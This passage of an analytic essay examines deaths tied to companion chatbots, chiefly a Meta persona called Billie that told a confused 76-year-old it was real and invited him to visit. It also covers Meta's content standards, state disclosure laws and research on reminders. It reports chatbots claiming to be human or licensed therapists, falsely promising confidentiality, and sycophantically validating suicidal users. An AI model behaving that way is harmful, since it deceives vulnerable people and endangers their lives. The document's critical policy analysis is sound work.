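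The trip is weaker evidence about the claim of love, because people also travel to see friends. Bue had asked her to wait because he treated the confession as coming from a real person. Horwitz's article describes him as infatuated, and he may have been, but in the lines it quotes he is fond and flustered, and at one point more cautious than the chatbot.

Horwitz did not date the messages. The chatbot had proposed a weekend, and 25 March was a Tuesday, so Bue may have waited several days or may not have wanted to wait for the weekend. After Linda hid his phone, he apparently had no access to the chat, so no new message could have urged him on or corrected him during those last hours.

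### Whether he was ever playing

Nothing in the conversation sets up a story. Unlike Sewell, Bue did not choose a name or part for himself or describe imaginary actions. The facts he gave about himself, including his stroke, were true. According to Horwitz, he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play or started any intimate contact. Horwitz told Hendrix that only the chatbot directly pushed physical romance.

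The best evidence that Bue was playing along is the word "sister". A user who understood that Billie was a character would enjoy the silliness of a 76-year-old man having a young woman as his older sister, and would reply in the same spirit. If Bue was doing this at the start, he had stopped by the time he asked whether she was real.

"Are you kidding me" shows that he had considered one innocent explanation, that she was joking. He may never have considered that she was a computer program. On Facebook, people who ask whether somebody is real usually suspect a fake profile or a swindler, as Linda did with the friend in New York. His question could therefore have meant "Are you serious?", "Are you who you say you are?" or "Are you a human being?", and the honest answer to all three was no.

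Of the messages published in the three cases, only Bue's ask whether the chatbot is real. By asking, he moved the conversation outside any story, which Davidson's actor could not do by shouting "Fire!" The reply about blushing pulled it back in, rather like the bee stings that Odile offered Martin.

Even a private game of make-believe, in Walton's sense, needs someone who is pretending. Bue was not pretending, and it is doubtful that software can. The people who knew that Billie was a character worked at Meta, and they were responsible for making sure that users knew it too.

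### What the screen showed

Meta displayed a notice at the top of the chat that read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed it out of view, and Bue would have had to scroll up to see it again. The letters "AI" stayed on screen, in small type under Billie's name.

Even a careful reader might not have learned from the notice that there was no Billie to visit, because it describes only how the messages were written. Someone who knew that phones suggest replies could have thought a woman was using AI to help her write. The letters "AI" under the name are clear only to people who already know what they stand for. Julie identified the chatbot as soon as she saw it, whether from the label or from experience. Linda, a retired nurse with no reported confusion, did not know what her daughter meant.

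A blue check mark appeared beside Billie's profile picture throughout the chat. Meta says the mark signals an authentic profile. Another of Horwitz's articles, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes a programme costing up to $349.99 a month that gives businesses a similar badge to assure users that Meta has authenticated their profiles. Billie's profile was authentic in the sense that Meta ran it, but a man wondering whether the woman in the picture was who she claimed to be could easily have taken the mark as confirmation.

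The check mark also matters because Meta itself put it on Billie's profile and has explained what it means, whereas philosophers disagree about whether anyone asserts what a chatbot generates. The mark appeared outside the persona's messages, where a notice would go, but it suggested to a confused reader that Billie was real.

Billie's place in the inbox was also misleading. Other companion apps imitate texting programs, as Voinea and colleagues complained, but Billie was inside a real one. Bue had used Messenger for years to write to people he knew, and every other conversation in his inbox that Horwitz mentions was with a real person. Alison Lee, who once worked in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that users have been conditioned to treat these message sections as personal, and that placing chatbots there makes them seem more human. Horwitz told Hendrix that a user has to download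 Replika or Character.AI and register an account, whereas Meta's companions are already in the inbox. Bue therefore never had to download an app with a name like Character.AI, which would have given him at least some indication that the characters were invented.

### A character Meta wrote itself

Users make most of the thousands of chatbots on Meta's platforms by filling in a template, but Meta made Billie itself. It introduced her in autumn 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, many of them linked to athletes, rappers and influencers. The first version of Billie had the face of Kendall Jenner, a model and reality television star. Meta promoted Billie as "your ride-or-die older sister", and Jenner appeared in an advertisement for her.

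The original Billie came with some signs that she was fictional. Users who recognised Jenner could see that a celebrity had lent her face to a character with another name, in a publicity campaign with a cast of similar characters. Less than a year later Meta deleted the characters and called them a learning experience, but it left a variant of Billie running on Messenger, with a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman and an identical greeting. By the time Bue met her, Jenner's face and the rest of the cast, which had helped show that Billie was a character, were gone, and she still introduced herself as his sister.

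Meta wrote the persona, trained the model and ran the service, so no outsider can be blamed for the character's description, as one may be for Eliza's or Dany's. The description Meta wrote for Billie is not public and may not have mentioned romance. Billie was advertised as an older sister who gives advice. Flirting with her "brother" doesn't fit that role, so her confession of more than sisterly love reads like a departure from the character.

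Horwitz found that other Meta personas flirted too, which points to a common cause in the company's training or rules. He told Hendrix that flirting was "fully baked in" to the product and that a conversation would tend to go that way unless the user objected, for example by mentioning a spouse. Garcia's lawyers had similarly found that a Character.AI character soon started kissing even though its description ruled it out.

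According to Horwitz, Bue objected mildly. He wrote "Let wait and see", a polite request to slow down, and the model then proposed a weekend together. Bue had also mentioned his stroke and his confusion, in messages that were often garbled. Someone with no special training would have suspected from those messages that something was wrong. The model generated flirtatious replies, and as far as anyone has reported, nothing in Meta's system acted on the warning signs.

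### The Content Risk Standards

Horwitz also obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot replies Meta considered acceptable. According to the companion article that The Pulitzer Prizes reprints, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Employees and contractors used it when building and training the chatbots. A reply could be acceptable without being ideal, or even preferable.

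Horwitz reported that the standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them. A summary above one copy of his report goes further and describes guidelines that "allow" bots to claim they are real. The lack of a rule is weaker than explicit permission, but it may have had the same effect in practice, since a contractor who checked Billie's "I'm REAL" against the standards would have found nothing prohibiting it.

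The standards also covered false statements in general. One example allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Another allowed a false article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, but only if the chatbot added that the claim was untrue. This requirement was close to a fictional frame, because the label accompanied the false statement itself. Meta had no such rule for stories a chatbot invented about itself.

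There is a reasonable case for the difference. An article about a royal looks like news and can spread far from the chat that produced it, while people who talk to a persona can see the letters "AI" and mostly know that the character is made up. A reminder in every message would ruin the game. But that doesn't justify a chatbot answering an earnest question with a lie, and a rule limited to such questions would barely have disrupted the game.

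Meta's standards also identified requests that a disclaimer could not make acceptable. Under the standards, the chatbot was to refuse to create some sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, even if the user clearly understood that they were fake. As far as Horwitz reported, the standards did not also forbid the chatbot from inviting a user to meet in real life.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected an emphasis on keeping users engaged. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers in 2024 for launching digital companions too cautiously, and was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. In a podcast interview a few weeks after Bue's death, Zuckerberg said that most people have far fewer friends than they would like, and that chatbots would probably not replace human relationships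 but would complement them.

444's *Zuckerberg jóváhagyta, hogy kiskorúak is beszélhessenek szexbotokkal* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Reuters, describes emails and messages that New Mexico filed in a suit against Meta. In early 2024, safety staff objected to plans for romantic chatbots. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted to be less restrictive than the staff proposed and to let adults have conversations on sexual themes. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the state was picking out documents to paint an inaccurate picture. As reported, the argument inside Meta was about sex, romance and minors, and nobody in the published messages mentions the case of an adult who does not realise that the character is invented.

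### What Meta and the family said

Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people and start romantic conversations. Its only reported comment on the persona was that Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be, though neither Bue nor his family seems to have thought she was.

Stone acknowledged that the standards were authentic. After Reuters sent its questions, Meta removed passages that had allowed romantic role-play with children, and Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said that Meta's policy already banned such conversations but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change the provisions closest to Bue's case, which let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults. The company declined to provide the revised document.

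Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. The personas routinely offered themselves as possible love interests unless the reporter firmly turned them down. They often suggested meeting in person without being asked, and assured the reporter that they were real people. Billie proposed a date at Blu33, a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

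The test shows that the chatbot's replies to Bue were not a freak response to his garbled messages. Horwitz doesn't give the number of chats or publish them in full, so it is harder to say how often such replies occurred. The new invitation was in one way more dangerous than the one to 123 Main Street, because Blu33 exists and a user who went there would have found the place the chatbot named. Trains also run to Penn Station from New Brunswick, the town where Bue fell.

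Linda and Julie told Horwitz they were not against artificial intelligence. Linda could imagine a chatbot helping people her age out of depression, but she asked what right Meta had to put romance into social media. Julie could understand a company trying to hold her father's attention to sell him something, but she said that "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane."

She thought Billie had been giving him what he wanted to hear. That describes the chatbot's claim to be real better than its flirting, which he had tried to slow down. She asked, "Why did it have to lie?" She believed that if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, he probably wouldn't have thought someone was waiting for him. Nobody can be sure of that, given his confusion, but he kept asking whether Billie was real, which suggests he cared about the answer.

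On Butlin and Viebahn's account, the chatbot could not lie because it cannot make assertions. Julie's complaint still holds if she directs it at Meta, which could decide in advance how its chatbots would answer the question "Are you real?" Any designer of a lifelike character should expect that question. Horwitz told Hendrix that the family thought the answer should be a plain no, whatever disclaimer appeared at the top of the chat.

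Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Horwitz that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from a platform producing it, though the legal consequences of that difference were not yet settled. Horwitz told Hendrix more bluntly that Meta could not claim to be "just a platform" for words its own chatbot had generated.

### What has changed since

Most of the immediate reaction to the reports was about children. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced an inquiry into Meta's chatbot rules the next day, and in September his subcommittee heard Garcia's testimony about her son. On 25 August 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and two US territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including Meta. Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids* quotes them as saying that conduct unlawful for humans is "not excusable simply because it is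 done by a machine". The attorneys general also wrote that companies are the most immediate line of defence because they have immediate access to data about their users' conversations. That argument applies equally to a man who typed that he had had a stroke, although the letter was only about minors.

Twenty-eight attorneys general had already warned Meta in a May 2025 letter about sexually explicit chats with its assistant, after The Wall Street Journal reported on them in April. The report and the letter both came after Bue's death.

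In October Meta announced new controls for parents. Observatorul Prahovean's *Părinții vor avea control parental asupra chatboților AI utilizați de copii*, a Romanian article based on Reuters, reports that from 2026 parents would be able to switch off teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see the general topics of conversation. Meta also said it would adapt its AI for teenagers to the standard of a PG-13 film. The New Mexico filing, which became public in January, included messages from March 2024 in which employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. 444 quotes one employee saying that staff had pushed hard for a way to turn the AI off.

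New Mexico's case concerned sexual material and sexual advances that reached children on Facebook and Instagram, and the chatbots were one part of it. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Mills links the order to evidence about how Meta's social apps reached children, so it is at most an indirect ruling on chatbots.

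The largest settlement came the same month. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced on 26 August that Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to a judge's approval. By default, Meta would limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would also have to detect users under 18, remove children under 13, and accept an independent auditor. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta has denied the states' allegations.

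The attorney general's office listed no terms specifically about chatbots or AI characters. The suit dates from 2023, the year Meta launched Billie, and concerned features such as notifications and feeds. A limit on time in the apps might also shorten a teenager's chats with an AI character. Another term would forbid Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features, but it would be hard to apply to a persona's claim to be a woman in New York.

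All these protections depend on the user's age or on a parent managing the account, and Bue was 76. His wife, Linda, knew that he was confused and that something was wrong, but she had no setting to change and no way to see whom he was writing to. Her only control was to hide his phone. New York and Maine have passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not people, but these bind companies only in those states, and Bue lived in New Jersey.

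Meta told Reuters in August 2025 that it was revising the standards, and Horwitz told Hendrix the work was still in progress. The company has not announced a rule requiring its chatbots to answer truthfully when an adult asks whether they are real. The Decoder found that Billie's Instagram profile, "yoursisbillie", was no longer active, though Bue had written to the chatbot on Messenger.

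## Would notices and reminders have changed the outcomes?

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025, seven months after Bue died. No such law protected him, Sewell or Pierre during their chats. Still, the published messages allow a rough estimate of what such a rule would have done in each chat and which of the user's beliefs it might have corrected.

Four remedies are worth testing against the three conversations. A company can display a notice when a chat begins, or repeat it at fixed intervals. It can make its personas answer truthfully when users ask whether they are real. It can also have its system leave the story whenever a user mentions suicide or doing something in the real world. Legislators have mostly chosen notices, which cost little and are easy to check.

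### What the laws require

The New York State Legislature's *Notifications* (2025), section 1702 of the state's business law, requires companies that operate AI companions to notify users clearly and conspicuously that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice when an interaction begins, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. According to the law firm Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue.

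*New York AI Companion Models*, an unofficial compliance guide from PlainStamp, gives a longer script for the notice, which adds that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section does not include those words. New York's notice therefore contradicts a persona's claims about its identity but not its claims about its feelings, such as Dany's love for Daenero.

The Maine Legislature's narrower law, *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), has been in force since September 2025. It requires a clear notice only where a business uses a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, and it does not require a reminder. It applies to "trade and commerce", which certainly includes a shop's help desk, but the section doesn't make clear whether a free chat with a persona counts.

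California's SB 243 has a similar test for adults. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 13 October 2025, requires companies to display a notice if a reasonable person would be misled. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Companies also need a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law exempts video-game characters that can talk only about their game. This exemption comes close to recognising a fictional frame, and it sensibly excludes characters that can discuss the player's mental health.

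CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill hours after signing the 2025 reminder law. The bill would have barred under-18s from using chatbots unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law", which does part of what the vetoed bill would have done. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversing with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill.

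The new law regulates what the persona says. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, from simulating romantic interest, and from suggesting that the child needs to come back often. By default, a child's session ends after one hour and chatting for the day ends after two, and only a parent can change these limits.

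SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. As the text stands, California will have no rule requiring reminders for children in the six months between, though the general notice and the suicide protocol will remain.

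Other states have passed laws too. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* counts more than two dozen state laws on children's safety on social media and AI in 2026. Horwitz reported that Meta had supported an unsuccessful bill in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

### Whether a reminder does any good

The argument for reminders also applies to users who know they are talking to an AI. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who said that such users can still start to treat it as human. He thinks a reminder interrupts the growing attachment.

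Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that the interruption could make things worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. Like Bores, they hold that people in relationships with chatbots generally know the chatbot isn't human. But they think this knowledge is part of the attraction, because a chatbot won't judge its user or gossip about him at school. People feel closer to someone after confiding in them, so a reminder that the listener isn't human could encourage more confiding and a stronger attachment. It could also hurt an isolated person to be reminded that his one source of support is not a person.

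Their most serious worry is that a reminder might prompt a distressed user to think of leaving this reality to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo cited the final message of a young person who died by suicide. She did not name him, but the description fits Sewell. His case is weak evidence for this worry, since nothing published shows that a reminder prompted the message, and Character.AI's small notice had probably been on his screen for months. It does show a problem with the usual wording, because "not human" would not have corrected Sewell's apparent belief that he could reach Dany's world.

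The two researchers drew on studies of attachment and disclosure and did not report a trial of reminders. Campos-Castillo's university describes them as urging others to study how reminders affect dependence and which wording is best (Michigan State University, 2026).

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which is relevant to part of the dispute, randomly assigned people to chat with Replika for three weeks or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what is evidently the same trial, with 183 participants. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. But participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. This pattern did not appear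 among the word-game players. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

That gives Bores some support, because people who saw the software as more human also tended to feel more influenced by it. But it doesn't show that a notice would reduce either the perception or the influence. The experimenters did not test notices, and they assigned people to Replika or word games, not to seeing Replika as more or less human. The experiment also lasted only three weeks and used volunteers, so its results may not apply to a boy who used a chatbot for ten months and hid what he was doing.

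*Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, warns of greater risk to people whose illness affects how they revise beliefs or test them against reality. A notice relies on the reader to do both. This may have mattered for Pierre, whose state of mind in those weeks is uncertain, and very probably did for Bue, whose wife said that his brain "was not processing information the right way".

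### A therapist under a warning label

A persona's messages can also contradict a notice. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups asked state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Their complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), reports their tests of some of these characters.

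Character.AI's most popular therapist chatbot, called "Therapist", had 46 million interactions and the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). The company displayed a notice in smaller type that read "This is not a real person or licensed professional." When asked whether it was licensed, the chatbot named two counselling credentials. When asked for a licence number, it replied that a code of ethics forbade giving one out.

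The testers then created their own trauma therapist character and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The character still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number, but the state's register listed nobody under that number. A Meta character called "therapyy" claimed licences in Washington, New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions, and offered a link for checking them that did not work.

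A user has better reason to believe the notice than the chatbot. The company knows whether it employs therapists, and the notice admits something that makes its service less attractive. The chatbot's answer is weak evidence because its honesty is in doubt. But this reasoning requires the user to realise that the notice and the replies come from different sources, which the screen made hard to see. The company itself displayed the "licensed" tagline, in larger type than the warning.

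The reply has other advantages over the notice. It comes later, it answers the user's own question, and in the case of the licence number it gives a reason for the missing proof. People tend to treat a direct answer as more reliable than small print. If a sign in a shop rules out refunds but a shop assistant says the rule doesn't apply to coats, most customers will believe the assistant.

The notice also disappeared after the first exchanges. After the testers stopped writing, Character.AI emailed them about ten different therapist characters over the next eighteen days. The emails carried no warning.

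The notice also did not address everything the characters claimed. Both companies' chatbots promised that the conversation was confidential, while both privacy policies allowed the companies to use it for other purposes. A user who had read the notice and believed that "Therapist" was not a real person could still believe this promise, since banks and clinics use software that keeps information confidential. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a related "therapeutic misconception", in which simulated empathy leads users to overestimate what a chatbot can do for them.

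The complaint points out that ChatGPT did not claim a licence or promise confidentiality in this way, so better behaviour was possible. Maine has since regulated the therapy service itself. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says state law prohibits offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Ungovr, an unofficial tracker, dates the law to 13 April 2026.

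The complaint also quotes Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found that Character.AI's companions claimed to be "real" despite the disclaimers. These findings, like the tests by Reuters and by Garcia's lawyers, show that false answers were easy to get in 2024 and 2025. They come from small numbers of chats and give no rate, so they don't show how often an ordinary user who asked would have got one.

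### The remedies in the three conversations

The table applies each remedy to the published messages as if it had been in force at the time. It uses the New York timing for notices.

| Remedy | Pierre and Eliza | Sewell and Dany | Bue and Billie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | Triggered daily. Corrects a belief he apparently didn't hold, that Eliza was human | Triggered daily. Corrects a belief he apparently didn't hold, that Dany was human | Triggered before he had asked anything. Corrects his belief that Billie was a woman |
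| Reminder every three hours | Triggered only in very long sessions. Same belief | Probably triggered on some days, but not in the last exchange. Same belief | Probably never triggered |
| Truthful answer to a reality question | Triggered only if the rule covers promises. Corrects the belief that Eliza could save the planet | Not clearly triggered by any published message | Triggered just before he asked for her address. Corrects his belief that she was real |
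| Leaving the story | Triggered by the last exchange at the latest. Addresses the danger more than a belief | Triggered in September and that winter. Triggered at the end only if the system understood "home" | Triggered when they began to plan a visit. Corrects his belief that there was someone to visit |

Pierre and Sewell would have learned nothing new from a notice at the start. It would have been most likely to help Bue. "Not communicating with a human" is plainer than Meta's line about messages "generated by AI", and he would have seen it again if he wrote on more than one day. But it would have scrolled out of view, as Meta's own notice did, unless Meta had fixed it in place. New York's section requires the notification to be conspicuous but does not specify how long it must stay visible.

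Under the reasonable-person test in Maine and California, Meta might not have had to give any further notice. The company could have argued that the letters "AI" under Billie's name were enough for a reasonable reader, and a judge might have agreed. Bue was confused, and the test is not based on readers in his condition.

The three-hour reminder interval fits none of the cases well. Bue's correspondence with Billie takes about five minutes to read, and even a slow typist would hardly need three hours to write his half. Pierre wrote every morning and evening, but La Libre gave no session lengths. Sewell must have had long sessions, and California's new daily limit would have affected those more than a reminder, because it ends the chat. On 28 February he wrote to Dany only briefly, so a timed reminder would not have appeared. New York's opening notice would have appeared as he opened the app,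 which is the kind of moment Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

A rule about truthful answers fits Bue's case almost exactly. When he asked whether Billie was real, a truthful answer would have given him the one fact his family didn't have when they tried to stop him. He might have forgotten it or not understood what an AI was, so the reply would have had to say very simply that there was no woman and no apartment.

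None of the notice laws would have required that reply. New York, Maine and, for adults, California require the company to give notice but have no rule about the persona's answers. Meta could have displayed a compliant notice while the chatbot wrote "I'm REAL" underneath, though a general law against deceptive practices might still have applied. SB 1119 restricts such claims, but only for children. Adults would benefit only if the company didn't determine its users' ages, because it would then have to give all of them the children's protections.

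A rule that covered only the chatbot's identity would have done nothing for Pierre, because he already knew that Eliza was a chatbot. If the rule also covered promises, it would have applied when he offered to sacrifice himself in return for Eliza saving the planet. A plain answer that the software could not do this would have addressed the belief that probably most needed correcting. Sewell's nearest equivalent was "What if I told you I could come home right now?" He phrased it in the language of the story, so a system built to detect questions about reality would probably have missed it.

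The rule about leaving the story deals with the danger directly, whatever the user believes. New York's suicide protocol covers suicidal thoughts "expressed by a user", whereas California's also aims to prevent the software from producing suicidal content. Pierre's last exchange with Eliza opened with the chatbot asking about his wish to die. California's protocol ought to have stopped that message, while New York's would have responded to what he wrote, in that exchange or earlier.

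Both laws call for referring the user to a crisis service, but neither expressly requires the character to stop replying. Chai's later fix, which showed a hotline notice beside a reply that was still in character, might well have met New York's minimum. A hotline number is useful, but Sewell also needed the character to stop replying.

Detection is the weak point. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some explicit and some less so, to five companion apps and classed more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. Sewell's messages were explicit in September and again that winter, so a working system should have detected the risk then, months before the "come home" exchange.

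What would have followed is less certain. If a company judges that a child is in credible and imminent danger, SB 1119 requires it either to alert a parent or to offer a direct connection to a crisis line. The alert works only if the parent has linked an account. An alert would have been more useful to Sewell than any notice, because his parents and therapist did not know about the app. But that also means his parents might not have linked an account, in which case the law would have provided only the crisis line.

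A suicide filter would not have helped Bue. A crude one could have answered his remarks about dying and a heart attack with a hotline number and left the invitation in place. He needed a rule about what chatbots may ask users to do in the real world, which would have applied as soon as the chatbot proposed a trip to New Jersey, before he had asked whether she was real. None of the laws described here imposes such a rule for adults.

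Intervening when a character proposes a meeting would disrupt some role-play, since characters often arrange to meet in taverns and castles. But Billie's invitation named a real state and the coming weekend. A system could check for such details and ask the user, out of character, whether he was planning to go anywhere. Someone who was only role-playing could answer no and carry on.

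## Other explanations of the three deaths

Every remedy in the previous section assumes that something in the chats contributed to the deaths. That may be wrong, or the chats may have contributed in a way that has little to do with fiction. Earlier illness, a chatbot's tendency to agree, a plain falsehood or an unhappy attachment might explain as much as a misunderstood story does, and the explanation may differ among Pierre, Sewell and Bue.

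### Trouble that came before the chatbot

Pierre had withdrawn from his family and despaired about the climate long before he wrote to Eliza. Sewell's therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, according to his mother's complaint, and Sewell died five days after his parents took his phone. Bue had had a stroke and was waiting for a dementia screening. Perhaps all three were already in danger, and the chatbots' involvement was a coincidence.

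Researchers often use psychological autopsies to study the background to suicides. They interview people who knew the dead person, read any medical and coroners' records, and compare the results with those for people who did not die by suicide. *Risk factors for suicide in adults* (Favril, Yu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 37 such studies from 23 countries. About 71% of the adults who died by suicide had a mental disorder at the time, against 22% of the comparison group. The odds of a distressing event in the past month were about ten times as high among those who died. Social isolation, physical illness and conflict with a partner were also more common among them.

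No factor on the list is enough by itself. More than a fifth of the comparison group also had a mental disorder, and nearly three in ten of those who died had none that the researchers could identify. In similar research in Singapore, NHG Health's *IMH study* (2025) compared 73 people who died by suicide with 73 others of matching age, gender and ethnicity. Those who died showed an average of 4.2 out of ten recognised warning signs in their last week, against 0.8 for the others. About 38% of them had changed how much they took part in religious activities over the past year, as Pierre had at some point, but so had 18% of the others. Mythily Subramaniam, who led the study, said suicide is "never the result of just one factor".

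Her conclusion counts against both the claim that a chatbot alone killed anyone and the reply that an illness alone did. If a man with brittle bones falls on an unlit staircase and breaks his hip, his bones and the darkness both help to explain the injury. To know whether Pierre would have lived without Eliza, we would need to know how those six weeks would have gone without her.

His widow is convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Matt Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died in April 2025 after months of writing to ChatGPT, is equally sure about his son. "He would be here but for ChatGPT," he said in an interview quoted in Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). Relatives know things that nobody else does, but *The epistemology of death*, an article on psychological autopsy, warns that grief, guilt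 and social expectations shape what they report. According to *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers*, which relied on interviews with parents, parents forget or deny a dead child's problems, but they may also overstate depression because the label helps them explain the death.

The evidence for illness has the same weakness. Much of the evidence linking suicide to mental disorder comes from diagnosing the dead through interviews with the bereaved, a practice that Hjelmeland, Dieserud and colleagues questioned in *Psychological Autopsy Studies as Diagnostic Tools* (2012). In Pierre's case, not even a diagnosis of this kind is public.

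The order of events also does not show whether the app harmed Sewell. He gave up basketball, fell asleep in class and received his diagnoses after he joined Character.AI, as one would expect if the app harmed him or if he was becoming ill at 14 and turned to it for comfort. The loss of his phone just before he died fits the finding about recent distressing events, though Favril and colleagues studied adults, and work or school conflict had one of the weakest associations in their analysis. Losing the phone also cut him off from Dany, so this evidence for the vulnerability explanation is partly about his relationship with the chatbot.

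Bue died in an accident, so the research on suicide does not apply to him. His confusion probably explains why he believed the chatbot and why his family could not dissuade him, but not why he was hurrying to a station with a packed bag that night. He was going because the chatbot had invited him.

Vulnerability therefore explains Pierre's death much better than Bue's. Pierre's hopelessness came before the chatbot's replies, but it does not explain why the chatbot replied as it did.

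### Agreement, with or without a character

Many language models tend to affirm what users tell them, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model would go along with a love story, a conspiracy theory or a despairing view of the climate, and could do harm without a fictional frame. Lawsuits against OpenAI allow a rough test of this explanation, because people generally use its ChatGPT as an assistant rather than as a character in a story.

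Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they say in their complaint that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant". They allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replied that he had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In its filing, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

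Both sides could be describing the chats accurately, as with the conflicting accounts of Dany's replies. A hundred referrals do not help much if the conversation continues anyway. OpenAI told reporters that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

The mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2025, similarly alleges that ChatGPT went from being a useful resource to a confidant and then an unlicensed therapist, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, 24. She said ChatGPT's replies to Alice were "validating her emotions", JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports. Her complaint also alleges that the chatbot criticised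 Alice's partner and crisis hotlines, according to Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). The chatbot may have been agreeing with complaints Alice had already made, but the press reports do not include her messages.

The suit closest to Pierre's case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias had used ChatGPT for homework, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over three months the replies led him from Stoicism to nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. Like Pierre, he apparently began with an earnest question about ideas, and nobody mentions a character or a game.

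His parents say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found none. If so, such a death can occur without the kind of vulnerability that Favril and colleagues measured. But relatives in the Singapore study said they had been unable to tell stress from serious illness, so a family can sincerely but mistakenly report that nothing was wrong.

These are allegations. Reuters counted 18 similar suits pending against OpenAI in California when Carrier filed hers. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder and suicide in one family go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but the judge did not find that ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

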